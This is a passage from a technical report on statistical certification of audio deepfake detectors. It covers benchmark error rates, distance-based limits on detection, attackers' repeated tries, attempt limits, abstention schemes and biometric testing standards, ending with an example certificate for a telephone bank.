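Open models pose a mathematical difficulty. In a generator that draws codec tokens in sequence, such as VALL-E, a tiny change in the input can change one token, and every later token may then change as well. The straight line therefore becomes a set of unconnected points rather than a curve. Trying every sequence is infeasible, because with 1,024 possible tokens and 50 tokens per second, four seconds of speech allow about 10⁶⁰² of them.

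F5 avoids this problem because it does not choose tokens. It turns random noise into speech in a series of small steps. But each step runs a large network again, so a verifier would have to analyze the equivalent of a network many times deeper. The noise also consists of thousands of random numbers, and a line through the space of possible noise covers a negligible part of what the generator can produce.

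The generator's output is also long. The XLS-R and AASIST detector takes 64,600 samples, about five times as many values as a 64 × 64-pixel colour image. Yuan and colleagues write that faces of 256 × 256 pixels exceed what certifiers can handle. XLS-R is also a transformer with 24 layers, whereas the competition's organizers describe image transformers whose designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

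A much smaller version might still work. The tester could take a small open generator that represents each voice as a list of numbers, fix the text and the noise, and verify a small detector along the line from one voice to another. The proof would cover every intermediate voice, but only for that one sentence. Sampling would give a nearly as strong guarantee with far less work. If 10,000 random points on the line produced no failures, the tester could conclude at α = 10⁻⁶ that at most 0.14% of the line fails. The proof would be worth the extra work only if that last 0.14% mattered, as it does when an attacker can search the line for a voice that passes.

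## Does a certificate say anything about generators that were not sampled?

Sampling and joint verification both require a generator that the tester can run. Kushnir and colleagues describe PV-VASM as a way to verify detectors against "unseen" speech generators. This is correct if "unseen" means absent from the detector's training data, but not if it means unavailable to the tester.

The bound can be calculated in the same way for a generator that is absent from the training data, because the calculation does not use the training data. Most published bounds from before fine-tuning are probably for such generators.

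A tester may not have access to a generator because nobody has released it yet, because a criminal group keeps it private, or because a commercial service has replaced its model without changing the name. PV-VASM then has no scores from which to compute a bound. Each bound that Kushnir and colleagues report for a generator is based on at least 3,000 recordings made with that generator.

A certificate for one generator also implies nothing about another. Even a detector that catches everything F5 produces could miss everything from a generator released next month, and its certificate for F5 would still be true. How much this matters in practice depends on how much a detector's accuracy varies between generators.

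### Older detectors on newer generators

In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight existing detectors, without fine-tuning, on English and Spanish speech from seven text-to-speech and three voice conversion systems. They made 4,600 fakes and ten processed copies of each, using MP3 and AAC compression, three kinds of noise, two kinds of resampling, two speed changes, and volume normalization. The table gives the EER in percent, overall and for three conditions.

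| Detector | Overall | Unprocessed fakes | White noise at 10 dB | MP3 at 64 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-ASVspoof5 | 29.0 | 26.7 | 17.4 | 48.4 |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 39.2 | 41.0 | 32.3 | 42.5 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 43.2 | 46.5 | 33.3 | 47.2 |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | 44.4 | 39.9 | 61.2 | 39.8 |
| RawNet2 | 47.0 | 51.3 | 27.9 | 50.1 |
| Wav2Vec2-ASVspoof5 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Wav2Vec2-DF | 55.5 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 54.1 |
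| AASIST2 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 67.5 | 53.7 |

The best overall EER, 28.98%, is far too high for a bank. EER also varied widely by generator. ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 10.2% on the text-to-speech system GLM-TTS and 62.7% on the voice converter OpenVoice v2. No detector had an EER below 41% on another converter, Seed-VC.

Oddly, white noise improved four of the detectors. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently. A simpler explanation is that the dataset contains processed copies of only the fakes, while all 3,028 real recordings are unprocessed. A detector that tends to label noisy audio as fake therefore scores better without being any better at recognizing synthetic speech. One that tends to label clean audio as fake scores worse, which would explain the EERs of 60 to 70%. The noise results are weak evidence of how these detectors would perform on a noisy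 phone line, where real speech is noisy too.

The benchmark has other limits. The detectors are older public models. One of them, ECAPA-TDNN, is a speaker verification model that Sharma and Wang adapted by measuring how far each recording lies from the average of real speech. No clip is longer than four seconds, and the three voice converters account for 65% of the fakes. Sharma and Wang did not test older fakes against the same real recordings, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar real speech rather than the new generators.

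### Stronger detectors

Newer systems do much better. In *Teffic-Audio*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with 590 million parameters on 14 collections of fakes and five additional collections of real speech. Its EER was 1.454% over 14 public test sets combined and 7.031% on the hardest set. The XLS-R and AASIST detector released by Tak and colleagues had a combined EER of 19.607% on the same 14 sets.

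Much of the improvement came from the distortions that Lin and colleagues applied during training. Replacing a standard set with a wider one that included codecs, lost packets, room echo and background noise cut the combined EER from 5.896% to 1.454%, with no new generators in the training data. Some of the apparent weakness against new generators may therefore be due to unfamiliar sound quality.

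The detector's training data include the official training portions of many of the test collections. In-the-Wild and SONAR are two exceptions, and the detector's EERs on them were also low, at 1.321% and 0.251%. This is good evidence that the detector generalizes to new collections, although the generators that produced those fakes may have appeared elsewhere in its training data.

The company Podonos keeps the labels of its benchmark private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report the October 2026 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. The test set has 2,262 real English clips and 2,262 fakes from about 25 recent generators, most of which Podonos does not name. Two detectors from Neural Defend, which is Selvarajan, Verma and Singh's company, made three errors each. Of the 28 systems tested, 13 were at least 95% accurate, but nine of the 11 that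 anyone can download were between 47.6% and 62.9% accurate, close to chance. The weak results on VoxENES are therefore typical of older public models but not of the best current detectors.

The benchmark does not show that the leading detectors can handle generators their developers have not encountered. The known generators include ElevenLabs and F5, which any vendor can use for training, and the real speech comes from three widely used public collections. The vendor also ran its own detectors and sent Podonos the predictions. There are no published results broken down by generator.

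The ImageCLEF 2026 contest came closer to testing unavailable generators, because each team had to detect fakes that other teams had made with undisclosed systems. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes an entry that caught all of these fakes after training on only 480 real recordings and 2,400 fakes. But the entry ranked the 11,520 test files by score and labelled only 960 of them as real. It also labelled every file with a sampling rate other than 16 kHz as fake, because all the reference recordings had that rate. It flagged 11.25% of held-out real recordings as fake. Because the entry labelled so many files as fake, its perfect detection of fakes is weak evidence of generalization. The ranking also requires a batch of files, so a bank that has to judge one call at a time could not use it.

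In *RADAR Challenge 2026*, one of the newest open evaluations, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on more than 100,000 recordings in English and several Asian languages, with compression, resampling, noise and reverberation. They report that robust detection is still difficult under these conditions.

### Sampling the generators themselves

A tester could draw generators at random from a population, as is done with speakers for a distribution-level certificate. The sample size is then the number of generators, regardless of how many recordings each one supplies. If none of 25 randomly drawn generators fools a detector, at most 11% of the population can fool it, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 1% would take 299 generators. The collections that Lin and colleagues used for training contain at most 58 generators each.

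This guarantee would cover unsampled generators, but only those in the population the tester drew from. A system built next year is not in that population, so the tester can cover it only with an assumption that links it to the older generators.

### When two generators are close enough

The simplest such assumption uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one set of recordings:

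d(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no recordings in common. Let A be the set of all recordings that the detector accepts as bona fide, so that the failure rate q(g) is the probability that g's output lands in A. If a new generator g′ is within distance τ of a sampled generator g, then

q(g′) ≤ q(g) + τ.

A company can sometimes bound τ from the way it built its system. If it sends 2% of requests to a new model and the rest to the old one, τ is at most 0.02, whatever the new model sounds like. A certificate with a 1% tolerance for the old system then holds for the mixture with a 3% tolerance.

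An outsider would have to estimate τ from recordings, and this does not work. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that for continuous data, an upper bound on the distance that is valid at error level α without assumptions about the distributions must equal 1, which makes it useless, with probability at least 1 − α, even if the two distributions are identical.

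To see why, suppose a tester draws 10,000 recordings from each of two identical generators. Then suppose the tester draws at random from two fixed libraries instead, each holding a trillion recordings that one of the generators made in advance. The libraries have no recording in common, so the distance between them is 1. But 10,000 draws from a library will almost never include the same recording twice, so the tester gets the same kind of sample as before. A procedure that gives a limit below 1 for the identical generators will also give a limit below 1 for the libraries, which is wrong.

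Digital audio is discrete, but it has too many possible outcomes for that to help much. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, with K possible outcomes, just telling identical distributions from clearly different ones can take on the order of K^(2/3) samples. A codec-based generator can produce roughly 10⁶⁰² token sequences for four seconds of audio, so this would require about 10⁴⁰¹ samples.

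A tester can easily get a lower limit on the distance τ by training a classifier to tell the two generators apart. If the classifier is right a share *a* of the time on equal numbers of recordings from each, the distance is at least 2a − 1, as Garland (2026) explains for text in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives methods for turning such results into limits with a stated confidence. An accuracy of 80% means that τ is at least 0.6, which is too large for a certificate to transfer usefully using this distance. An accuracy of 50% doesn't establish that τ is small, because a better classifier might still tell the generators apart.

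Even a good way to measure τ would help little here, because it would need recordings from the new generator, and a tester who has those recordings can count the detector's failures on them directly.

### Adding noise before comparing

Hore and Barber propose measuring the blurred total variation distance, which is the distance after adding the same kind of random noise to both sets of recordings. Samples can give a valid upper limit on this distance. With 20,000 recordings from each generator and α = 0.001, the limit is only 0.019 above the blurred distance between the two samples. This limit would extend a certificate to the new generator for a detector that adds the same kind of noise to every recording before deciding.

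The noise must be strong enough to blur separate recordings into each other. Otherwise, in a space with many dimensions, two samples can stay almost completely separate even if they come from the same generator, which puts the limit close to 1. For data spread throughout a high-dimensional ball, Hore and Barber show that the noise on each number has to be at least roughly 1/√(log n) of the ball's radius, where n is the number of samples. If four seconds of speech behaved like this, the noise would have to be about 38 dB louder than the voice, ignoring a constant in the theorem.

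Speech probably needs less, because it occupies a small part of the space of all waveforms. Hore and Barber prove that when data lie on a flat subspace, only the number of dimensions the data use matters. They leave open whether this extends to curved ones, which seem to describe speech better.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Total variation distance treats two recordings as completely different even if they differ in only one audio sample. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how different they are. It is the smallest average distance between paired recordings, over all ways of pairing the recordings of one distribution with those of the other.

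Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use it to certify a model that adds random noise to each input before classifying it. Take one pair of recordings that are a distance r apart. After Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation distance between their two clouds of noisy copies is 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, so the model's chance of being right can differ by no more than that. This function flattens out as r grows, so its average over all pairs is no larger than its value at the average distance W. The accuracy on the two distributions therefore differs by at most

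2Φ(W/2σ) − 1.

The certificate holds only if W has a known limit and the shift leaves labels unchanged. A shift between two speech generators meets the second condition, because everything they produce is spoof. The limit on W is the crucial assumption, and the theorem provides no way to find it for a generator that the tester has never run.

The method works well when a distribution shifts through a simple change with adjustable settings. Kumar and colleagues certified image classifiers against shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. An audio version could use random gain. If the gain has a standard deviation of 10 dB and an unknown phone system changes call volume by 1 dB on average, the detector's accuracy falls by at most 4.0 percentage points. This limit holds even if a few calls change by much more, as long as the average stays at 1 dB.

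A new generator differs from an old one in more than volume. If no gain setting turns one generator's output into the other's, the distance between them measured in gain is infinite. If distance is measured between waveforms instead, W is finite but probably very large. Two unrelated four-second recordings at an RMS level of 0.1 are about 36 apart. If the best pairing of two generators' outputs were no closer than that, limiting the loss of accuracy to five percentage points would require adding noise about 69 dB louder than the speech.

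A distance between learned features could be much smaller, and the same theorem would apply if the detector added its noise to the features. But someone would still have to justify a limit on how far future generators can move in that feature space.

### The limit on every detector

Total variation distance also limits what any detector can achieve, including one that nobody has built yet. This time, let P be the distribution of generated speech, Q that of real speech, and A the set of recordings that the detector labels as spoof. Its detection rate is P(A) and its false-alarm rate is Q(A). By definition, these differ by no more than the distance between the two distributions:

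detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d(P, Q).

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this argument for text, but it does not depend on the medium.

Suppose the distance between real speech and a generator's output is 0.6, and a bank allows false alarms on 1% of genuine calls. No detector can then catch more than 61% of the fakes, so no valid procedure can reliably certify a detector for this generator at a failure tolerance below 39%. The two error rates must add up to at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the EER cannot be below 20%. This bound on the sum is known as Le Cam's lemma, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) discusses it for generated images.

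Some summary scores, such as the area under the curve (AUC), can be high even when a detector misses many fakes. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher spoof score than a random real recording. For a distance d, it can be as high as d + (1 − d²)/2. At a distance of 0.6, the AUC can therefore reach 0.92, although the detector misses at least 39% of fakes at the bank's false-alarm rate.

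Having several recordings from the same source can raise the best accuracy a detector could reach. By a formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the distance between n independent real recordings and n independent fakes is at least 1 − 2e^(−nd²/2), where d is the distance for a single recording. With d = 0.6 and 26 recordings, it is at least 0.98, so the best possible detector would have error rates that add up to 2% or less. Sentences from one phone call share a voice and a line, so they are not independent, and 26 of them would probably help less than 26 independent recordings.

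A group of real speakers can also be much closer to the fakes than the overall distance suggests. Garland shows that if a share s of people are within distance d of generated output, a detector with detection rate b must flag at least s(b − d) of all genuine recordings. Suppose 5% of a bank's customers call over a neural codec that leaves their speech within 0.1 of a generator's. A detector that catches 90% of that generator's fakes must then falsely flag at least 80% of the genuine calls from that group, or 4% of all genuine calls.

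### How far apart are real and generated speech?

If a detector is good, the distance between real and generated speech must be large. On the Podonos test set, Selvarajan and colleagues calculate that their detector's error rate is at most 0.20%, at 95% confidence. If the clips are independent draws, the distance there is at least 0.996, so the ceiling hardly matters for these generators and this kind of clean English speech. The best detector on VoxENES would prove only that the distance is at least 0.42, probably because the detector is weak rather than because the fakes are close to real speech.

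The total variation distance of 0.996 includes every difference between the real and generated recordings, not only those caused by synthesis. The real clips come from three speech collections with their own microphones, rooms and sentences. A clone of a bank customer's voice, speaking the customer's usual phrases over the same phone line, might be much closer to the customer's real speech.

Phone lines also bring real and generated speech closer together, since processing that treats both alike can reduce the distance between them but never increase it. Podonos has made telephone versions of its test set but has not yet published results for them.

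For text, Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the distance shrank as language models improved. There seem to be no comparable estimates for successive speech generators. King writes that synthetic speech has been getting more natural for many years, but naturalness to a listener does not measure that distance, because a fake can fool people and still contain traces that a detector finds easily.

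Nobody knows a useful upper limit on the distance for any current generator. Hore and Barber's theorem applies to real and generated speech as well as to two generators, so failed attempts to detect a generator's output cannot prove that it is undetectable.

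## What does a certificate promise when an attacker chooses the conditions?

A probabilistic certificate bounds the failure rate only for texts, voices and settings drawn at random, even if the tester has sampled the generator thoroughly. An attacker can try again after a rejection and pick whichever voice or generator works best.

If each fake passes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N fakes passes is

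1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Failure rate per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The first row corresponds to the 20% bound that Kushnir and colleagues calculated for ElevenLabs after fine-tuning. The true failure rate is probably much lower, but the bound allows an attacker an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Even a tolerance of 0.1% allows a 63% chance in a thousand tries.

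A bank that wants to keep the chance of any failure below 1% over ten tries needs a failure rate of about 0.1% per try. At α = 10⁻⁶, certifying this rate takes about 13,750 draws without a failure. Keeping the same 1% limit over 100 tries takes ten times as many draws.

### Picking the weak spot

In practice, an attacker's tries are rarely independent. If the detector misses every clone of 1% of customers and catches all others, ten tries against one randomly chosen customer succeed 1% of the time, compared with 9.6% if the tries were independent. Dependence can also raise the attacker's chance of success. But if each try on its own follows the certified distribution, the chance of at least one success in N tries cannot exceed N × q, where q is the failure rate per try. For five tries at a failure rate of 1%, that limit is 5%.

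An attacker does more damage by choosing the fake, because a chosen fake no longer follows that distribution. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, gives an example with ten types of fake. One system catches nine types every time and always misses the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. A second system detects 85% of every type. If an attacker picks a type at random for each try, the first system is better: the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 65%, compared with 80% for the second. An attacker who knows about the tenth type beats the first system on the first try, but has a 15% chance per try against the second.

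Error rates can differ just as much between speech generators. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) reports that one detector, a convolutional network, had an EER of 4.93% on one family of fakes (A14) and 80.18% on another (A12).

A tester can account for an attacker's choice of generator by certifying each generator separately. If the failure rate is below ε for every generator on a list, it is also below ε for any mixture of them, so an attacker who picks from the list cannot raise it above ε. The same method works for voices, but each voice needs its own sample. Attackers can also alter a fake specifically to get past a detector, and a low failure rate under random conditions does not limit how often this works. A worst-case certificate would limit it, but for audio such certificates cover only very small changes.

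### Limits on attempts and repeated checks

An operator can reduce N by limiting failed attempts. The July 2025 digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, allow five consecutive failed biometric attempts, or ten if the system has adequate detection of fakes. The system must then impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and must switch biometrics off after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with such detection. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), from the industry group behind passkeys, also records a limit of five attempts.

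NIST recommends that testing show an acceptance rate for fakes below 7%. At exactly 7%, an attacker would have a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, and a 99.9% chance in 100. This risk is tolerable only because NIST also requires a physical authenticator, such as a security key, alongside the biometric. The guidelines don't allow voice to be used for biometric comparison at all.

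Limiting attempts per account doesn't limit the total number of attempts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 fraudulent calls to 10,000 different accounts would produce ten acceptances on average. The limit also applies only to attempts that reach the operator, so it offers little protection for a detector that anyone can download and run.

Another option is to require several recordings from each caller and accept the caller only if all of them pass. Three checks would reduce a failure rate of 20% to 0.2³ = 0.8% if they were independent, but recordings from one call are not. If the detector always misses a particular cloned voice, the second and third checks add nothing, and the rate could stay at 20%. The extra checks also reject more genuine callers, since a false alarm rate of 1% per recording can rise to almost 3% per call.

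A tester should therefore treat each whole call as one draw and count how many fake calls get through. ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), requires this for ordinary biometric systems. According to the standard, estimates from single attempts can be quite inaccurate because successive attempts are correlated.

### Abstaining when a generator could have made it

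A detector can abstain on some inputs. The system in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) certifies an image as authentic only if no generator on a list can reproduce it closely, and otherwise abstains.

For each generator G, the system works backwards from the image x to an input that should recreate it, using a caption as the prompt. It then runs G on that input and compares the result with x. The comparison combines four measures of similarity, from individual pixels to the content of the picture, into a score a_G(x) between 0 and 1. A low score means a faithful copy. The rule is:

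certify x if a_G(x) ≥ τ_G for every G on the list; otherwise abstain.

When the system abstains, it returns the copy as evidence that somebody could have generated the image. A certificate lists the generators, the thresholds and the calibration date, so the operator can withdraw it when a new generator reproduces the image.

Hashmi and colleagues set each "safety" threshold τ_G so that at most 1% of generated calibration images pass. They then recalibrate on images with small, deliberate pixel changes to get a stricter "security" threshold. For the open generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the safety threshold is 0.0365 and the security threshold is 0.038. The security threshold covers only the kind of change used in the calibration. The 1% is also estimated from a sample, so if 10 of 1,000 generated images pass, the true share could be as high as about 1.7%, at 95% confidence.

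With a 1% target, the chance of at least one false certificate in 100 independent tries can still be 63%. Hashmi and colleagues generated 100 images from one prompt, and the best scored 0.0148, far below the threshold. But even that score is lower than the roughly 0.0155 implied by the average similarity values of their generated images. The prompt probably produced images that were unusually easy to reproduce, so the test is weak evidence about other prompts.

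The method is slow and often abstains. Checking one image against one generator takes 11.67 seconds on one graphics card, and checking it against five takes almost a minute. An image with the average similarity values of the paper's real photographs would score about 0.022, so the system would not certify it against Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 1,116 passed the threshold for a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 passed the thresholds for four configurations from 2024. This test does not establish Hashmi and colleagues' conclusion that better generators are shrinking the set of images that anyone can certify, though the conclusion may be true. They reproduced the Reddit images with only one generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and applied all five thresholds to those scores, so fewer images passed because the threshold rose from 0.015 to between 0.035 and 0.038.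 Faithful copies get low scores, so a higher threshold means that the newer generators copied some of the generated calibration images less faithfully. Hashmi and colleagues instead attribute the rise to more faithful copies.

### What speech would need

Hashmi and colleagues also tried their method on 100 videos, but ignored the sound. For speech, F5 is the most natural candidate, because it is a flow-matching model like Stable Diffusion 3, and such models can be run backwards fairly reliably. The system would use a transcript instead of a caption, and would also need a reference sample of the speaker and new measures of similarity. Each threshold would have to be calibrated on speech that had passed through the relevant phone lines.

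Generators built on neural codecs would be harder to handle. A codec can rebuild almost any real recording closely from its tokens, so a system that abstained whenever a close copy was possible would abstain on nearly all genuine speech. It might be better to test whether the generator was likely to produce those tokens, but that would be a different method with its own calibration. The list would still not cover commercial services that keep their models private.

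*Towards Reliable Audio Deepfake Attribution and Model Recognition* (2025) applies a simpler form of abstention to speech. Its classifiers identify the source of a fake and answer "unknown" when their confidence is too low. The cut-off is set to give at least 85% accuracy on the training data. Abstaining makes the answers more cautious, but this training accuracy does not guarantee an error rate on new recordings.

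### Choosing thresholds with a guarantee

An ordinary detector can also abstain if it has two thresholds. In the small example with ten real recordings and ten spoofs, the detector could label scores above 0.65 "bona fide" and scores below 0.33 "spoof", and pass the recordings in between to a person. It would then abstain on five of the 20 recordings and label the other 15 correctly.

Kushnir and colleagues suggest adapting PV-VASM to thresholds other than 1/2. The new threshold would replace 1/2 in the formula for the weights. Counting failures works with any threshold, as long as the tester chooses it before seeing the test scores.

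A tester can set the threshold from the sample of fakes. Suppose the detector accepts only recordings with a higher bona fide score than all 688 randomly drawn fakes. The probability that this rule lets through 1% or more of the generator's output is at most 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or just under 0.001, as in the earlier calculation with filter settings. But one very convincing fake could push the threshold so high that few genuine callers pass. With 2,000 fakes, the tester can instead set the threshold so that seven of them pass and still have the same guarantee.

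This doesn't cover false alarms, which need their own sample of genuine calls and their own limit. If the detector rejects 20 of 2,000 independent genuine calls, the true false-alarm rate is below 1.9% at an error level of 0.001. When both limits have to be low and the scores of real and fake speech overlap, the detector can meet them only by abstaining more often. The certificate should include the share of calls on which the detector abstains, because a detector could meet both limits by abstaining on every call.

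### Paying for draws and starting again

Fakes from a commercial generator cost money, or at least use up an allowance. If a detector caught all 3,000 of the ElevenLabs recordings that Kushnir and colleagues used, counting would give an upper bound of 0.46% on its failure rate at α = 10⁻⁶. An attacker could still have up to a 4.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

To promise less than a 1% chance of failure over ten tries for each of ten generators, with a total error level of 10⁻⁶, a tester would need about 16,000 draws without a failure per generator, or 160,000 in all. Accepting an error level of 0.001 for each generator would reduce the requirement to about 6,900 draws per generator.

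Any change to the detector ends the certificate, even fine-tuning that makes it better on average. The tester can often run the new version on the stored fakes instead of buying more, but the stored set loses its value if developers train on it or keep adjusting the detector until it passes. Error levels also add up, so 50 successive certificates at α = 0.001 have up to a 5% chance of including a false one.

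When the generator changes, the old recordings no longer represent it. A commercial service may not announce such a change, so the operator would have to buy a fresh sample from time to time. If the detector catches all 299 fakes in a monthly sample, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is still below 1%. A sample of this size is enough to notice a serious decline, but too small to renew a certificate that bounds the failure rate at 0.1%.

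### What biometric laboratories certify

Laboratories have tested fingerprint and face recognition for years, and companies describe the products that pass as certified, but they use the word in a different sense from this report. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes one such programme, in which certification means that a service meets published criteria, not that anyone has proved a limit on its failure rate.

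The two ISO/IEC standards have different scopes. ISO/IEC 19795-1 covers error rates in normal use and explicitly excludes people who try to subvert the system. Under its statistics, 300 independent trials without an error support an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. It requires testers to report the system, the people tested, the environment and the thresholds, but estimates of uncertainty are optional. It also deprecates the EER as a summary, in favour of measures that reflect the consequences of errors in the actual application.

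ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers deliberate fakes presented to the sensor, which for voice would include fake speech played through a loudspeaker held to a microphone. It does not cover fakes fed digitally into a phone call. Testers report the error rate separately for each type of fake, and the rate for a given level of attacker skill and resources is that of the most successful type. The standard warns that results for one set of fakes do not apply to another, that a different laboratory may get different results, and that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

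In its comments on NIST's draft guidelines (2023), the Biometrics Security iTC complains that the 2017 edition of the testing standard mainly defines measures and gives little information about how to test resistance. A separate security standard from ISO/IEC (2020) adds minimum test sizes, maximum error rates, pass criteria, and penetration testing, in which experts look for weaknesses.

The main advantage of laboratory testing over a probabilistic certificate is that an expert searching for weaknesses may find the one voice that always passes, which random draws could easily miss. But a search that finds nothing puts no limit on the failure rate, and its value depends on the skill of the people searching. A bank would benefit from both, with the expert's findings listed next to the certified rate.

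### What a usable certificate should list

The entries below describe an imaginary detector for a telephone bank.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 4.2, including loudness normalization and cropping to four seconds |
| Decision rule | Accept above 0.97, reject below 0.20, otherwise pass the call to a person; thresholds fixed before the test |
| Source of fakes | One named generator and version; sentences from a published list; speaking rate of 0.9 to 1.1; a new random speaker for each clone |
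| Audio changes | One named phone codec, with its range of bitrates; background noise at an SNR of 15 to 30 dB; all settings drawn evenly |
| Label rule | Real speech remains bona fide after the codec; every clone is spoof |
| Missed spoofs | 0 of 13,809 accepted, so below 0.1% at α = 10⁻⁶, by counting |
| False alarms | 20 of 2,000 genuine calls rejected, so below 1.9% at α = 0.001 |
| Abstentions | 130 of 2,000 genuine calls; 900 of 13,809 fakes |
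| Results by group | No misses among 7,000 female and 6,809 male voices, so below 0.21% for each group at α = 10⁻⁶ |
| Repeated tries | Ten per account, with at most a 1% chance of success if the fakes are random draws |
| Not covered | Other generators, deliberately altered fakes, and voices selected because they pass |
| Validity | Date of the test; ends when the detector, a threshold or the generator changes |
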